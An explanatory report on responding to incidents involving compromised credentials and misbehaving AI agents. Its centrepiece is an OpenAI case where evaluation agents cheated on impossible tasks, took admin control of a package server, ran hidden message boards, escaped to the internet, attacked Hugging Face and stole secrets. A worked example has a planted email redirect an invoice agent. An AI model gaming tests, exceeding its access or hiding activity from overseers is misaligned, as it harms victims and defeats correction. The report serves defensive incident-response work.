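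Missing one credential during rotation can leave an attacker with access, as happened at Grafana Labs. Malware from the TanStack attack ran on its build machines at 19:21 on 11 May and stole credentials. The company believed it had rotated all of them, but it had missed one belonging to an automated account. Nothing visible happened for 60 hours. On the morning of 14 May, an attacker used that account to make a malicious change, and six hours later began copying the company's code. Grafana Labs received a ransom demand on 15 May and refused to pay.

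The attacker copied the whole collection of code, including private projects and some business contact details, but did not reach customers' production systems. Even so, it took until late on 17 May to suspend or rotate the last credential the attacker might have reached. Staff then scanned 1,200 code repositories for tampering, and the company froze all but critical software changes for just over a week.

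Grafana Labs could have spent the first three hours isolating machines and listing every credential without losing anything, because the attacker didn't use the missed one until days later. Being thorough mattered more than being fast in that case, but in the August attack the worm used stolen tokens within minutes, so speed mattered a great deal. Responders usually can't tell which kind of attacker they have, which is a reason to revoke the most dangerous credentials early and keep looking for the rest.

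Responders can sometimes limit a stolen token without revoking it. About 20 minutes after learning of the attack, a TanStack maintainer removed the rest of the team's permission to change the project's code, in case their computers were infected. GitHub would still have accepted a token stolen from one of those people, but the token could have done much less. The monitor in the published source code checks only whether the token is valid, so it should not react to a loss of permissions. This method works only where someone else can remove the token owner's permissions, and it would not protect the owner's private projects.

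Responders also don't fully control when the trap goes off, because a token can expire by itself or a colleague who hasn't seen the warning can revoke it. Waiting is therefore not completely safe even for the infected computer.

If a team has to choose between a possible wipe and a token that is doing harm, the wipe is often the smaller loss, because it affects one person's files, most of which a backup can restore, while a live token for a popular package can be used to infect thousands of other people's machines. Teams can usually avoid this choice by disconnecting the laptop first, which takes less time than finding the page for revoking a token.

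### Choosing the first step

The right first step depends mainly on what is still running, and on whether the attacker can make or collect new credentials.

| Situation | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A key has leaked, and nothing suspicious is running on the company's systems | Revoke the key | Create a new one |
| The company's own agent is misusing a key that only it needs | Stop the agent and revoke the key together | Create a new key after the clean-up |
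| The company's own agent is misusing a key that other systems also need | Stop the agent | Rotate the key at once, and store the new one where the agent can't read it |
| Malware on a machine may react when a service refuses a token | Isolate or suspend the machine | Copy the evidence, remove the trap, then revoke from a clean computer |
| The same malware is present, and the attacker is already using the token | Isolate every machine known to be infected, then revoke within minutes | Keep the machines offline until the trap is gone |
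| An intruder may have a signing key | Replace the signing key | Revoke the tokens, and wait for any that nobody can revoke to expire |
| An intruder holds several credentials and may notice the response | List the credentials as quickly as possible | Revoke them all and cut the intruder's connections together |

In the second row, doing both together deals with the agent's other tools and any copy of the key already sent elsewhere. If only one person is available, they should start with the step that stops the faster harm. If an agent is deleting records through a database key, revoking the key may be quicker than finding every sub-agent, provided the database checks the key on each request and not just at login.

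When responders don't know whether malware is involved, a reasonable default is to isolate the machine and then use a different one to revoke the credentials. This takes a few minutes and protects against a trap like the one in May, but not one like November's. It also assumes that the agent runs on a machine the company can isolate. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, a monitor has no local computer to wipe unless the agent has also installed software on one, so there is usually less reason to delay the revocation.

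## The order of steps in OpenAI's response, June and July 2026

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI took offline a server that its own agents had compromised, saved the server's storage, revoked the agents' credentials and started building a replacement server. This is close to the order the standard guides recommend, but about two days later agents were using the replacement to reach the internet.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Many tried to cheat, often because their tasks were impossible. They ran in isolated environments but fetched software packages from one shared server running JFrog's Artifactory. They used that server to exchange messages and reach systems that should have been closed to them.

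Nearly everything known about the response comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined the agents' behaviour, but Greenblatt notes that OpenAI's remediation was outside their agreed scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. The responders' reasons are therefore much less clear than the actions they took and the timing of those actions, which are fairly clear.

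### The alert of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of the package server and created two accounts there. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

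OpenAI does not explain this advice. A cybersecurity test is bound to set off security alerts, so the responders may have been satisfied once they knew which test was responsible. But tracing an alert to a test doesn't show that the activity was allowed under the test's rules.

Earlier, on 26 May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board, along with cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The company now acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

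The compromise got worse as the run continued. Agents had downloaded a plugin for the package server on 26 June. At 04:55 UTC on 29 June, in the first confirmed case, they used a plugin to run their own commands on the server. By late on 4 July they were sending the server so many requests that it stopped working. Responders looked again only after that outage, eight days after the first alert.

### The response of 5 July

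All times here are in UTC.

| Time | What OpenAI did | Usual name for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July, 19:50 | Opened a security incident after finding an unauthorised account, plugins and changed settings | Detection |
| Later on 5 July | Took the server offline | Containment |
| Later on 5 July | Preserved its storage | Evidence capture |
| Later on 5 July | Revoked the agents' credentials | Containment |
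| 5 and 6 July | Removed a shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests agents could make | Eradication |
| 6 July, 01:16 | Brought a rebuilt server online | Recovery |
| 7 July | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations | Recovery |

OpenAI also paused some evaluations while it worked, according to Greenblatt. No step in this list seems to have come too early. The responders isolated the server before cleaning up, saved its contents before replacing it, and removed the shared credential before giving new work access to the replacement.

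Keeping the old server's storage probably allowed OpenAI to later date agents' activity there back to 20 April. Rebuilding the server was also safer than cleaning it. OpenAI's description of what the responders found mentions one unauthorised account, but its later timeline lists two. Deleting only the known account would have left the other in place, while a freshly installed server would have neither.

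At 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent reached a public website through it. That figure probably overstates how long the new defences held, because cybersecurity evaluations were off until 7 July. The earliest transcripts that the outside investigators examined begin at about 21:00 that evening, three hours before the agent reached the website.

### What the 5 July response missed

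The responders had the right order for a compromised server, but the server was only part of the problem.

On 27 June, responders found agents using the server as a message board. OpenAI reports that eight days later, the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of the message board or of how much the communication between agents mattered. It doesn't explain why the finding hadn't reached them. A leader who knew about it would have had reason to ask what the agents were telling one another and which other runs had read the messages.

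OpenAI also fixed only part of the cause. It blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, but the agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody knew about. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites JFrog release notes that credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws, though OpenAI may have found some of them in its own later searches. Delaying the restart by a few days might not have uncovered the flaw the agents used next.

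The agents' reason for attacking the server hadn't changed either. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved in the company's internal tests, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI restarted the evaluations, it gave new agents the same motive. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood even the later attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security issue, and only afterwards as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

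Finally, the responders cleaned the server but left whatever the model had learned in its weights. OpenAI had trained this model, its main research model, while the first message board existed and agents could reach the internet. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI assured him the switch to a new server erased every old message. On 8 July, the model's agents started a new board, this time putting their messages in folder names. In the first three hours of the main board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

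It's unclear how much the training contributed, and no published experiment compares this model with a version trained without the board. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. It believes the habit grew out of training with an official tool for collaboration between agents, so restoring weights from before the first message board might not have removed it. The agent that started the main board also seems to have worked out the idea for itself, because it spent about seven hours experimenting with folders before it left a message for anyone.

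### Hugging Face cuts the agents off

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to find out how ExploitGym scored its answers. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, 11 July.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board suddenly stopped, including the most important organisers of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Nobody at OpenAI was responding to the attack yet, so the first step in containment happened by accident and was incomplete.

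The agents' activity fell but didn't end. Hugging Face later reconstructed 7,677 of their actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The decline may have been partly because the agents weren't finding what they were looking for. Those still running copied private source code on 13 July, and a few hours later they stole a signing key from OpenAI's package server.

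Stopping individual agents would have been even less effective, because they passed their work to other agents. One gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent then directed hundreds of others.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, and the investigators found a few that noticed. One considered making a new token to replace an expired one, saw that it lacked the necessary access, and decided to wait. Another attributed the errors to an overloaded service and also waited. A third posted on the message board that a credential no longer worked. These few examples suggest that blocked agents don't always look for another way in, at least not immediately.

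Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes its response in this order:

1. It detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts.
2. It closed the flaws the agents had used to get in.
3. It removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines.
4. It revoked and rotated the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution.

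The statement gives no dates for these steps, so the company may have revoked some credentials before it finished rebuilding. The company also improved its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

There was another delay when Hugging Face tried to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

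### Five and a half hours on 19 July

On 13 July, OpenAI did not notice that agents had stolen the package server's signing key, which let them make administrator tokens. The agents had left the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it and a program for making tokens in a part of the server's storage that any agent could read without logging in.

On 19 July, agents in a separate run found all of this, decrypted the key and made themselves administrators again. They ran on a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had also copied a signing key to an outside site, so deleting the files would not have closed this route, and OpenAI had to make the key itself useless.

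At 12:03 that day, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, the agents did a great deal:

- **14:43** They stole access tokens and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. These included credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.
- **15:59** They took full control of a machine on which the package server ran.
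- **16:35** They started a program with special privileges and tried to open a copy of a machine's disk. The attempt failed, but a second one soon succeeded.
- **16:48** They created another administrator account on the package server.
- **16:50 to 17:00** They took over parts of a live test environment, including connection points that other agents were using.
- **17:34** An agent solved one of the challenges that the test had actually set.

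Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They also created entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. This made the clean-up larger, because responders had to treat every secret the agents had read as compromised.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. Its alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also come at weekends. Staffing may therefore have played a part.

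### Removals and model shutdowns

Once the runs were stopping, OpenAI moved on to what the agents had left. In the first hours of 20 July, responders:

- shut down six groups of programs that agents had started
- disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages
- removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, including the one from the previous afternoon, which they deleted at 00:55
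- blocked two of the routes by which agents had gained extra privileges.

OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage. It blocked ExploitGym from running. At first it denied all outside network access to this kind of research work, and it later removed the package server from that environment. OpenAI does not give a time for replacing the stolen signing key, but an agent could no longer use a forged token on a server it couldn't reach.

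Responders saved a copy of the message board that day, with about 20 million files and folders. By then, agents had had administrator access for a day. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that they changed the record much but can't rule it out. Stopping the runs sooner would have made the evidence more trustworthy.

OpenAI also identified the victim because it preserved evidence. The agents had been storing files in somebody else's account on an outside service. OpenAI saved the files when it removed them, found Hugging Face credentials among them, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of the credentials and that OpenAI's server name had appeared in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. If responders had deleted the files without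 saving them, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

OpenAI withdrew the models more slowly:

- **By 23 July** staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models, and OpenAI had locked down the weights.
- **On 25 July** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model from the attack, along with models derived from it.
- **On 29 July** it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had found still running with little traffic.

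The first two entries are hard to reconcile, because nothing should have been left to stop on 25 July if the earlier reports were complete. The discovery on 29 July also shows that OpenAI still lacked a full list of where these models were running ten days after the alert.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's new procedures deal with several of these problems. The company now runs monitors that read models' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

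This rule changes what happens when responders are unsure. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. An alert from a test can still be real, so under the new rule, knowing that an alert came from ExploitGym would not be enough to let the run continue.

OpenAI is also developing a tool that can find and stop evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or test, and a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page. A new protocol for misaligned behaviour will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause work, isolate systems, notify victims or approve a restart. The protocol should make it less likely that a finding like the message board is not escalated beyond the on-call staff.

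OpenAI made more changes in the autumn. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes).

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but a page only helps if someone then stops the agents. OpenAI got an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, so the rule about pausing probably matters more than faster detection.

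### What a different order might have prevented

The clearest mistake in the order came on 27 June, when responders investigated the run but left it going. Stopping it would not have undone the administrator access that agents had gained the night before, but it would probably have prevented both the commands they ran on the server from 29 June and the outage on 4 July. It is much less certain that this would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which could still have happened if OpenAI had missed the message board and started a similar test a week later.

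Rearranging the steps of 5 and 6 July would have made little difference. The attack that began on 11 July could not have happened while ExploitGym was off, but keeping it off for longer would only have postponed the problem unless OpenAI used the time to find the message board, remove the impossible tasks or close the remaining routes to the internet.

Between 13 and 19 July, replacing the signing key would have stopped agents from using the stolen copy, but OpenAI didn't know that anyone had stolen it. Its one chance to learn more came on 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. If Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's server name and mentioned it then, OpenAI might have started its response two days earlier. The published accounts don't give the date Hugging Face found the name.

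If OpenAI had applied its new time limits to the 12:03 alert on 19 July and used both half-hours in full, it would have paused the runs by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. Every later action in the timeline depended on agents that were still running. This assumes that responders could have found and stopped all the runs quickly, which OpenAI's new tool is meant to make possible. The agents may already have regained administrator access by 12:03, so a quick pause might not have prevented that.

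There is less evidence that withdrawing the models sooner would have helped. OpenAI reports no further harm from them between 20 and 29 July, after it blocked the test and cut the network routes. Shutting down the main research model after the attack on Hugging Face would not have prevented reuse of the signing key, because the agents that found the key ran on another model.

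## Putting an agent back into service

OpenAI resumed its evaluations on a newly built server on 7 July, but the agents still had the same reason to break out and soon found another way. Besides rebuilding the systems, somebody has to decide whether it is safe to run the agent again. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to verify and strengthen containment first.

### What must be true before a restart

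Suppose the invoice agent had also been changing suppliers' bank details in the ledger because a planted email told it to. The company has stopped the agent, cleaned up the damage, and replaced the agent's credentials. Five things should be true before the company starts the agent again.

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The cause is known | Run one isolated copy with the suspected cause and one without it, and compare |
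| The footholds are gone | Compare accounts, jobs, hooks and settings with a known good list, then restart the machine and wait past every scheduled time |
| The credentials are new | Try each old one, and check that nothing can renew it |
| Monitoring would catch a repeat | Stage a harmless version of the incident and time the alert |
| Someone has the authority to approve | Check that the company named them before the incident, and show them the results of the other tests |

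The test for the cause takes many runs, because an agent may misbehave only some of the time. If a copy with the planted email changes bank details in 10 of 50 runs, and a copy without it never does in another 50, the email was very probably the cause. If the second copy also had a 20% chance of changing bank details in each run, it would get through all 50 without doing so only about once in 70,000 attempts.

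If nobody told the agent to misbehave, there may be no email to remove. The cause could be an impossible task, or an order to clear the backlog by Friday no matter what. The company then has to change the task or the agent's permissions instead, and test that change. If responders never find the cause, they can still restart the agent with so little access that a repeat would be tolerable, but they shouldn't give back the tools it used to do the damage.

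*AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, AWS's advice for companies that run agents on its cloud, warns that a stopped agent can restart with its old permissions if nobody has revoked its credentials. Trying the old key once doesn't fully test the revocation. NHIMG, an industry site about machine identities, recommends checking that no refresh process can recreate the access, then attempting the same privileged action through a different token, role or service account.

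AWS recommends recording what is normal for each agent, such as how much mail a customer-service agent sends, and raising an alert when the agent departs from it. The baselines AWS suggests adapt over time, so a baseline that kept adapting while the agent misbehaved may now include the misbehaviour. After an incident, the company should build a new baseline from records that predate it.

AWS would let software isolate an agent automatically but require more than one person to approve its return. This makes sense because an unnecessary stop usually causes some delay, while a premature restart can repeat the whole incident. At least one approver should not depend on the agent's work, since someone who does, such as an accountant with 300 unprocessed invoices, has a strong reason to say yes.

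### Why a quiet week proves little

An agent that has done nothing wrong for a week may not have met the situation that sets it off. If the planted instruction concerns a supplier who sends invoices on the first of the month, a week without incident in the middle of the month is hardly evidence that the agent is safe. Grafana Labs saw no sign of trouble for 60 hours before an attacker used the credential it had missed.

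Even if every task gives the agent the same chance to misbehave, ruling out a rare fault takes many tasks. If the agent has an independent chance *q* of doing harm in each task, the chance of *n* harmless tasks in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. So after 30 harmless tasks, the agent could still plausibly be doing harm in about one task in ten, and after 300, in about one in a hundred.

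An agent that handles 40 invoices each working day needs seven and a half working days to process 300. Counting tasks is better than counting days, as long as the count includes only tasks that resemble the one that went wrong. The company can reach its target sooner by testing an isolated copy of the agent on invoices from the affected suppliers and on new emails that use the same trick.

### Choosing a backup

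The company also has to decide what data the agent will work on. Suppose the company backs up its ledger every night at 02:00. The agent made its first bad write, a changed account number, at 15:00 on Wednesday 3 June, and someone noticed at noon on Wednesday 10 June. By then the agent had changed six suppliers' details, and the agent and the accountant together had entered 220 genuine invoices since the 3 June backup.

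| Choice | Genuine invoices lost | Bad writes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the backup of 10 June | 20 | All those made before 02:00 that day, including the first |
| Restore the backup of 3 June | 220 | None that anyone knows of |
| Repair the current ledger | 0 | Any that the responders miss |

Restoring the newest backup would lose only one morning's work, but it would also bring back nearly everything the agent did wrong. All seven backups from 4 to 10 June include the first false account number. If the company keeps only seven nightly copies, the clean one has already been deleted by the time anybody notices. Responders should stop backups from being deleted automatically as soon as they suspect a problem, even before they know which copy they need.

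Only the ledger appears clean in the 3 June backup. If the planted email arrived on 1 June, the mailbox backup from 3 June contains it, and restoring that backup would bring back the cause. There may also be bad writes earlier than the first one responders found. They should open the backup on an isolated machine, search it for known traces, and try an older backup if they find any.

Operators with 30 nightly copies can find the last clean one in about five tests by testing the middle copy and discarding half the remaining range each time. This works only if a trace of the problem, once present, appears in every later copy.

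Restoring the 3 June copy would mean re-entering 220 invoices, which would take 11 hours at three minutes each. Checking the current ledger might take one minute per entry, or under four hours in all. But if the person checking has a 95% chance of spotting each of the six false account numbers, there is about a one in four chance of missing at least one, and the next payment to that supplier would go to a thief.

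In this case the company can combine the two. The agent altered the supplier list, which is short and rarely changes, while nearly all the new work is in the invoice entries. The company could restore the 3 June version of the supplier list, add any genuine new suppliers by hand, and keep the invoice entries. It should still check those entries against the original invoices, because the agent had access to the entries too.

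Otherwise, the choice between selective repair and a full restore depends mainly on how many items are bad and whether the record of changes is reliable, as it does for an agent's memory. A full restore of a shared ledger would also erase the work other people have done since the first bad write, which is another reason to choose selective repair.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, in 48 small tests. Putting back the old file always recovered the original text, but erased any edits a colleague had made after the agent's. Restoring the old file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit was safer, but often left that edit in place. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's change. It kept the colleague's work when the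 two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they overlapped.

The same problem appeared in a database. Deleting a table that an agent had created made the database match its earlier state, but it also deleted a genuine row that somebody had since added to the table. A restored system that matches its earlier state may therefore be missing later work, so responders should check that this work has survived too.

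### Effects outside the company's systems

Restoring the ledger does not bring back money that has left the bank, and it may lead the agent to pay some invoices twice. A ledger from 3 June shows every invoice paid since then as unpaid, so someone has to enter those payments from the bank statement before the agent uses the restored ledger.

Restoring an agent from a saved state can make it repeat a payment it has already made. Payment services often ignore a repeated request if it is identical to the first, which protects ordinary programs that resume from a saved state. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restored language model writes its request afresh and may word it slightly differently, in which case the service treats it as a new payment. The paper demonstrates this in a small experiment, along with a related problem in which a restored agent reuses a permission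 it has already used. It proposes recording irreversible actions so that a restored agent either gets back the recorded result or explicitly starts a separate line of work.

The agent's notes need to go back to the same point as the ledger, because claims kept in an agent's context may no longer be true after a restore (*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, 2026).

Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for truly undoing an action:

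- There is a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is undoing the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A sent email fails the last of these even if the sender can delete it from the server. Draft ratings of 536 tools that agents can use put 115 in the class whose effects are hardest to undo. One author reviewed 148 of the ratings with suggestions from an AI and chose a higher class for 67, so the true number may be larger than 115.

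If the company can't undo an effect, it may be able to compensate for it with a new action that makes up for some of the harm. For the invoice agent, that might mean:

- **Messages.** Tell the recipients what was wrong and ask them to delete it. If a message contained a password or key, replace that too, because deleting the message doesn't make anybody forget it.
- **Payments.** Ask the bank to recall the money. If it does, the company has still lost time and perhaps a fee, and the supplier has still gone unpaid.
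- **Changes at other organisations.** Tell the organisation what the agent did and let it make the repair. The company should not use the agent's access to tidy up, since that may destroy evidence the other organisation needs, and the company may have had no right to that access in the first place.

The steps that undo an agent's actions generally run in the opposite order to the actions themselves. If the agent created a false supplier and then paid it, the accountant should recall the payment before deleting the supplier's record, because the bank will ask for the supplier's details.

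The list of effects has to be complete, so the company needs a link between each outside action and the record that led to it. *Always-On Agents* recommends such links so that when responders discover one bad record, they have a limited set of actions to compensate for. Of the 435 works the survey examined, only 27 offered any means of rolling back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several newer recovery systems for agents and finds that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services.

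### An agent that repairs first and prevents later

All this work is slow, but an agent may be able to do some of it. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which the agent responds to its own incidents. After each step, the agent checks whether a written rule describes what has just happened, such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". If so, it follows the rule's instructions to contain the harm and restore a safe state, then abandons its original task. After that, it writes a second rule that blocks similar plans in future. *AIR* calls this last step eradication, so in this system recovery comes before eradication.

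Xiao and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent, and people judged whether each repair had worked. A simulated household robot caused 143 incidents, and the system detected all of them and repaired 134. An agent using a web browser caused 47 incidents, of which the system detected 44 and repaired 43. For an agent that ran code, they treated 18 of the 25 types of incident as impossible to repair, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. The system repaired every incident of the other seven types.

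When Xiao and colleagues removed the written instructions and let the agent work out its own repair, success fell from 92% to 81% for the household robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. The repairs also took about 30% longer.

The preventive rules also worked well. In 100 coding tasks repeated over three rounds, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0. For the household robot, they fell from 67 to 5 to 2. But each round used the same sample of tasks, so these results don't show how well the rules would prevent a new kind of incident.

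Repairing first makes sense when the harm comes from a single step that has just finished. If a robot has poured coffee over a television, it should switch the television off before anyone writes a rule about pouring coffee. Repairs took between 10 and 26 seconds on average, while writing a rule took between 36 and 94.

This order is safe because the agent drops its task and nothing else is set to repeat the harm. It would not be safe for the invoice agent, because a rule against changing bank details does not remove the planted email, the false memory or the forwarding rule in the mailbox. Standard guides would count removing them as part of eradication. If responders corrected the ledger but left those three things in place, the agent could corrupt it again, perhaps in a way the new rule doesn't cover. Copies of the agent running in parallel could also repeat the harm before the rule exists.

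### What people want from a repair

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied what makes one repair better than another. They used language models to write 775 situations in which an agent had caused harm, with several possible repair plans for each. Twenty people with programming skills compared some of the plans and explained their choices. From these explanations, the researchers identified eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness, focus on the core problem and respect for the user's choices. Another 230 people then rated plans on all eight qualities and picked the plan they would want, giving 1,130 comparisons.

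People preferred fast, narrow repairs. With the other ratings held equal, one extra point on the five-point scale raised the odds that people chose a plan by about 29% for speed and 28% for focus, but lowered them by about 27% for thoroughness. The other five qualities had no clear effect. When two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

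The researchers then set up 50 tasks on a Linux desktop, each starting just after an agent had done some damage. In one, the agent had posted a file of employees' private details in a public chat channel instead of the accounting team's. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with two versions that wrote ten plans and chose the best before acting. One version chose with a list of the eight qualities, and the other with a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons. People who watched recordings preferred the trained version to Claude alone 67% of the time, a gain of 120 points on a chess-style rating scale. They preferred the version with the list 61% of the time, a gain of 75 points.

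Those results compare repairs with each other, so they don't measure how often an agent repaired the damage completely. Colleagues may have read the chat message, and even a better repair can't change that.

It is reasonable to prefer quick repairs while harm is still spreading, but this preference conflicts with the conditions for a restart. Someone whose invoices are late will like a plan that corrects six account numbers in ten minutes, and may see a search for hidden jobs as a waste of time. The company can fix the visible harm quickly and leave the agent off until the slower checks are complete. User satisfaction with the repair shouldn't count as evidence that the agent is safe to restart.

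### Whether the agent that caused the harm should help

An agent that still treats its change to the bank details as correct is a poor choice to fix them, even though it can work faster than any accountant and its context may contain the most convenient account of what it did. That context may also contain the planted instruction, and the agent could damage the evidence.

Neither study settles this question. Li and colleagues described the damage to the agent and told it that it was responsible, so they tested a model that had been given a new goal, not one still pursuing the old goal. In the tests of AIR, people had written the rules with the tested types of incident in mind. An agent in a real incident may not recognise that anything is wrong. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at repair, but that doesn't help if the agent is still following the wrong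 instruction.

A separate program or agent can do the repair instead. *POLAR* (2026) describes one system with a dedicated "Undo Agent", which lists the actions taken and reverses them, and another that prepares compensating actions while planning the work. POLAR's own system works out how to undo an action before the action happens, so a person can inspect the steps first. A separate agent should have its own credentials and a fresh context. If the original agent caused the harm without being instructed to, the separate agent should preferably also run on a different model, because another copy of the same model may behave the same way.

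The original agent can still be useful without tools. Responders could give a copy of its context to an isolated session, ask for a list of every supplier it changed, and compare the answer with the ledger's log. They should check any supplier that appears in only one of the two. The agent can reasonably repair a small, understood mistake that it can reverse, such as a file saved in the wrong folder. People or separate software should handle repairs that involve payments, outside messages or evidence.

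### Returning in stages

Once the five conditions hold, the company can gradually give the agent its tools back. The stages for the invoice agent might look like this, though the numbers are only examples.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Move on after | Stop again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Read invoices and draft entries for the accountant to make | 100 correct drafts, including some from staged attacks | It tries to write anything or to contact an unknown address |
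| Limited writes | Enter up to 40 invoices a day, but not change bank details, send mail or pay | 300 entries that match the original invoices | An entry has no invoice behind it, or the agent tries to get around a limit |
| Full access | Send mail and prepare payments, with a person approving each new payee | No further stage | A payment goes to an account the supplier hasn't confirmed, or nobody answers an alert in time |

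Payments and mail come last because a backup can repair a bad ledger entry but can't recall an email. Guidance on agents from six government agencies in five countries, which TinyFish quotes, recommends the same priority more generally, calling for "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature.

An agent that can only read the ledger and open web pages can still leak an account number by putting it in the address of a page. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for this on recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent had read any data, the rule required approval before it could contact an address that wasn't on an approved list. This would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify one. A rule that required approval only for writes would have paused 18. Across 1,209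 harmless runs, the stricter rule needed only nine more approvals, 1,904 instead of 1,895. The invoice agent should therefore not have open access to the web during the first stage.

Before restarting the agent, the company should write down the conditions for stopping it again, because people who have waited two weeks for the agent will be inclined to explain away a warning. These conditions should include attempts that a control blocks. If the agent tries to change a supplier's bank details and the ledger rejects the change, no money is lost, but the clean-up has probably missed something.

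After a stop, responders should look for the cause again instead of just returning the agent to the previous stage. The company should take a new backup before each stage. It should keep the clean copy from 3 June until the agent has worked with all its tools for at least one full month, long enough to handle every supplier's regular invoice.

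## Whether existing playbooks fit autonomous systems

Most companies with an incident-response playbook wrote it to handle human intruders and ordinary malware. Specialists disagree about whether companies can adapt these playbooks to agents or need new ones.

### Two views of the old phases

One view is that the standard phases still apply and only the work within them changes. In a talk abstract in the programme for a May workshop on AI incidents (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services calls the four-phase cycle in NIST's older manual "proven". He sees the problem as companies deploying AI systems faster than they update their response plans. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds that recent plans for AI emergencies generally use steps close to those four phases.

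The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Incident Response* (2026) takes the opposing view, arguing that the old playbooks stop working when the AI is autonomous. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), makes the milder claim that firewalls, malware detection and similar safeguards are essential but may not be enough to contain an AI that has escaped human control.

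The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the Cloud Security Alliance's alternative covers logging, detection, containment and governance, which the existing playbooks also cover.

NIST is doing some of both. Raunak and Cihon say that it plans to update its existing guidance for attacks on AI and write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The separate recommendations would presumably cover an agent that misbehaves without instructions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice on the May workshop's findings, lists an update to SP 800-61 as future work, along with possible new resources for developers.

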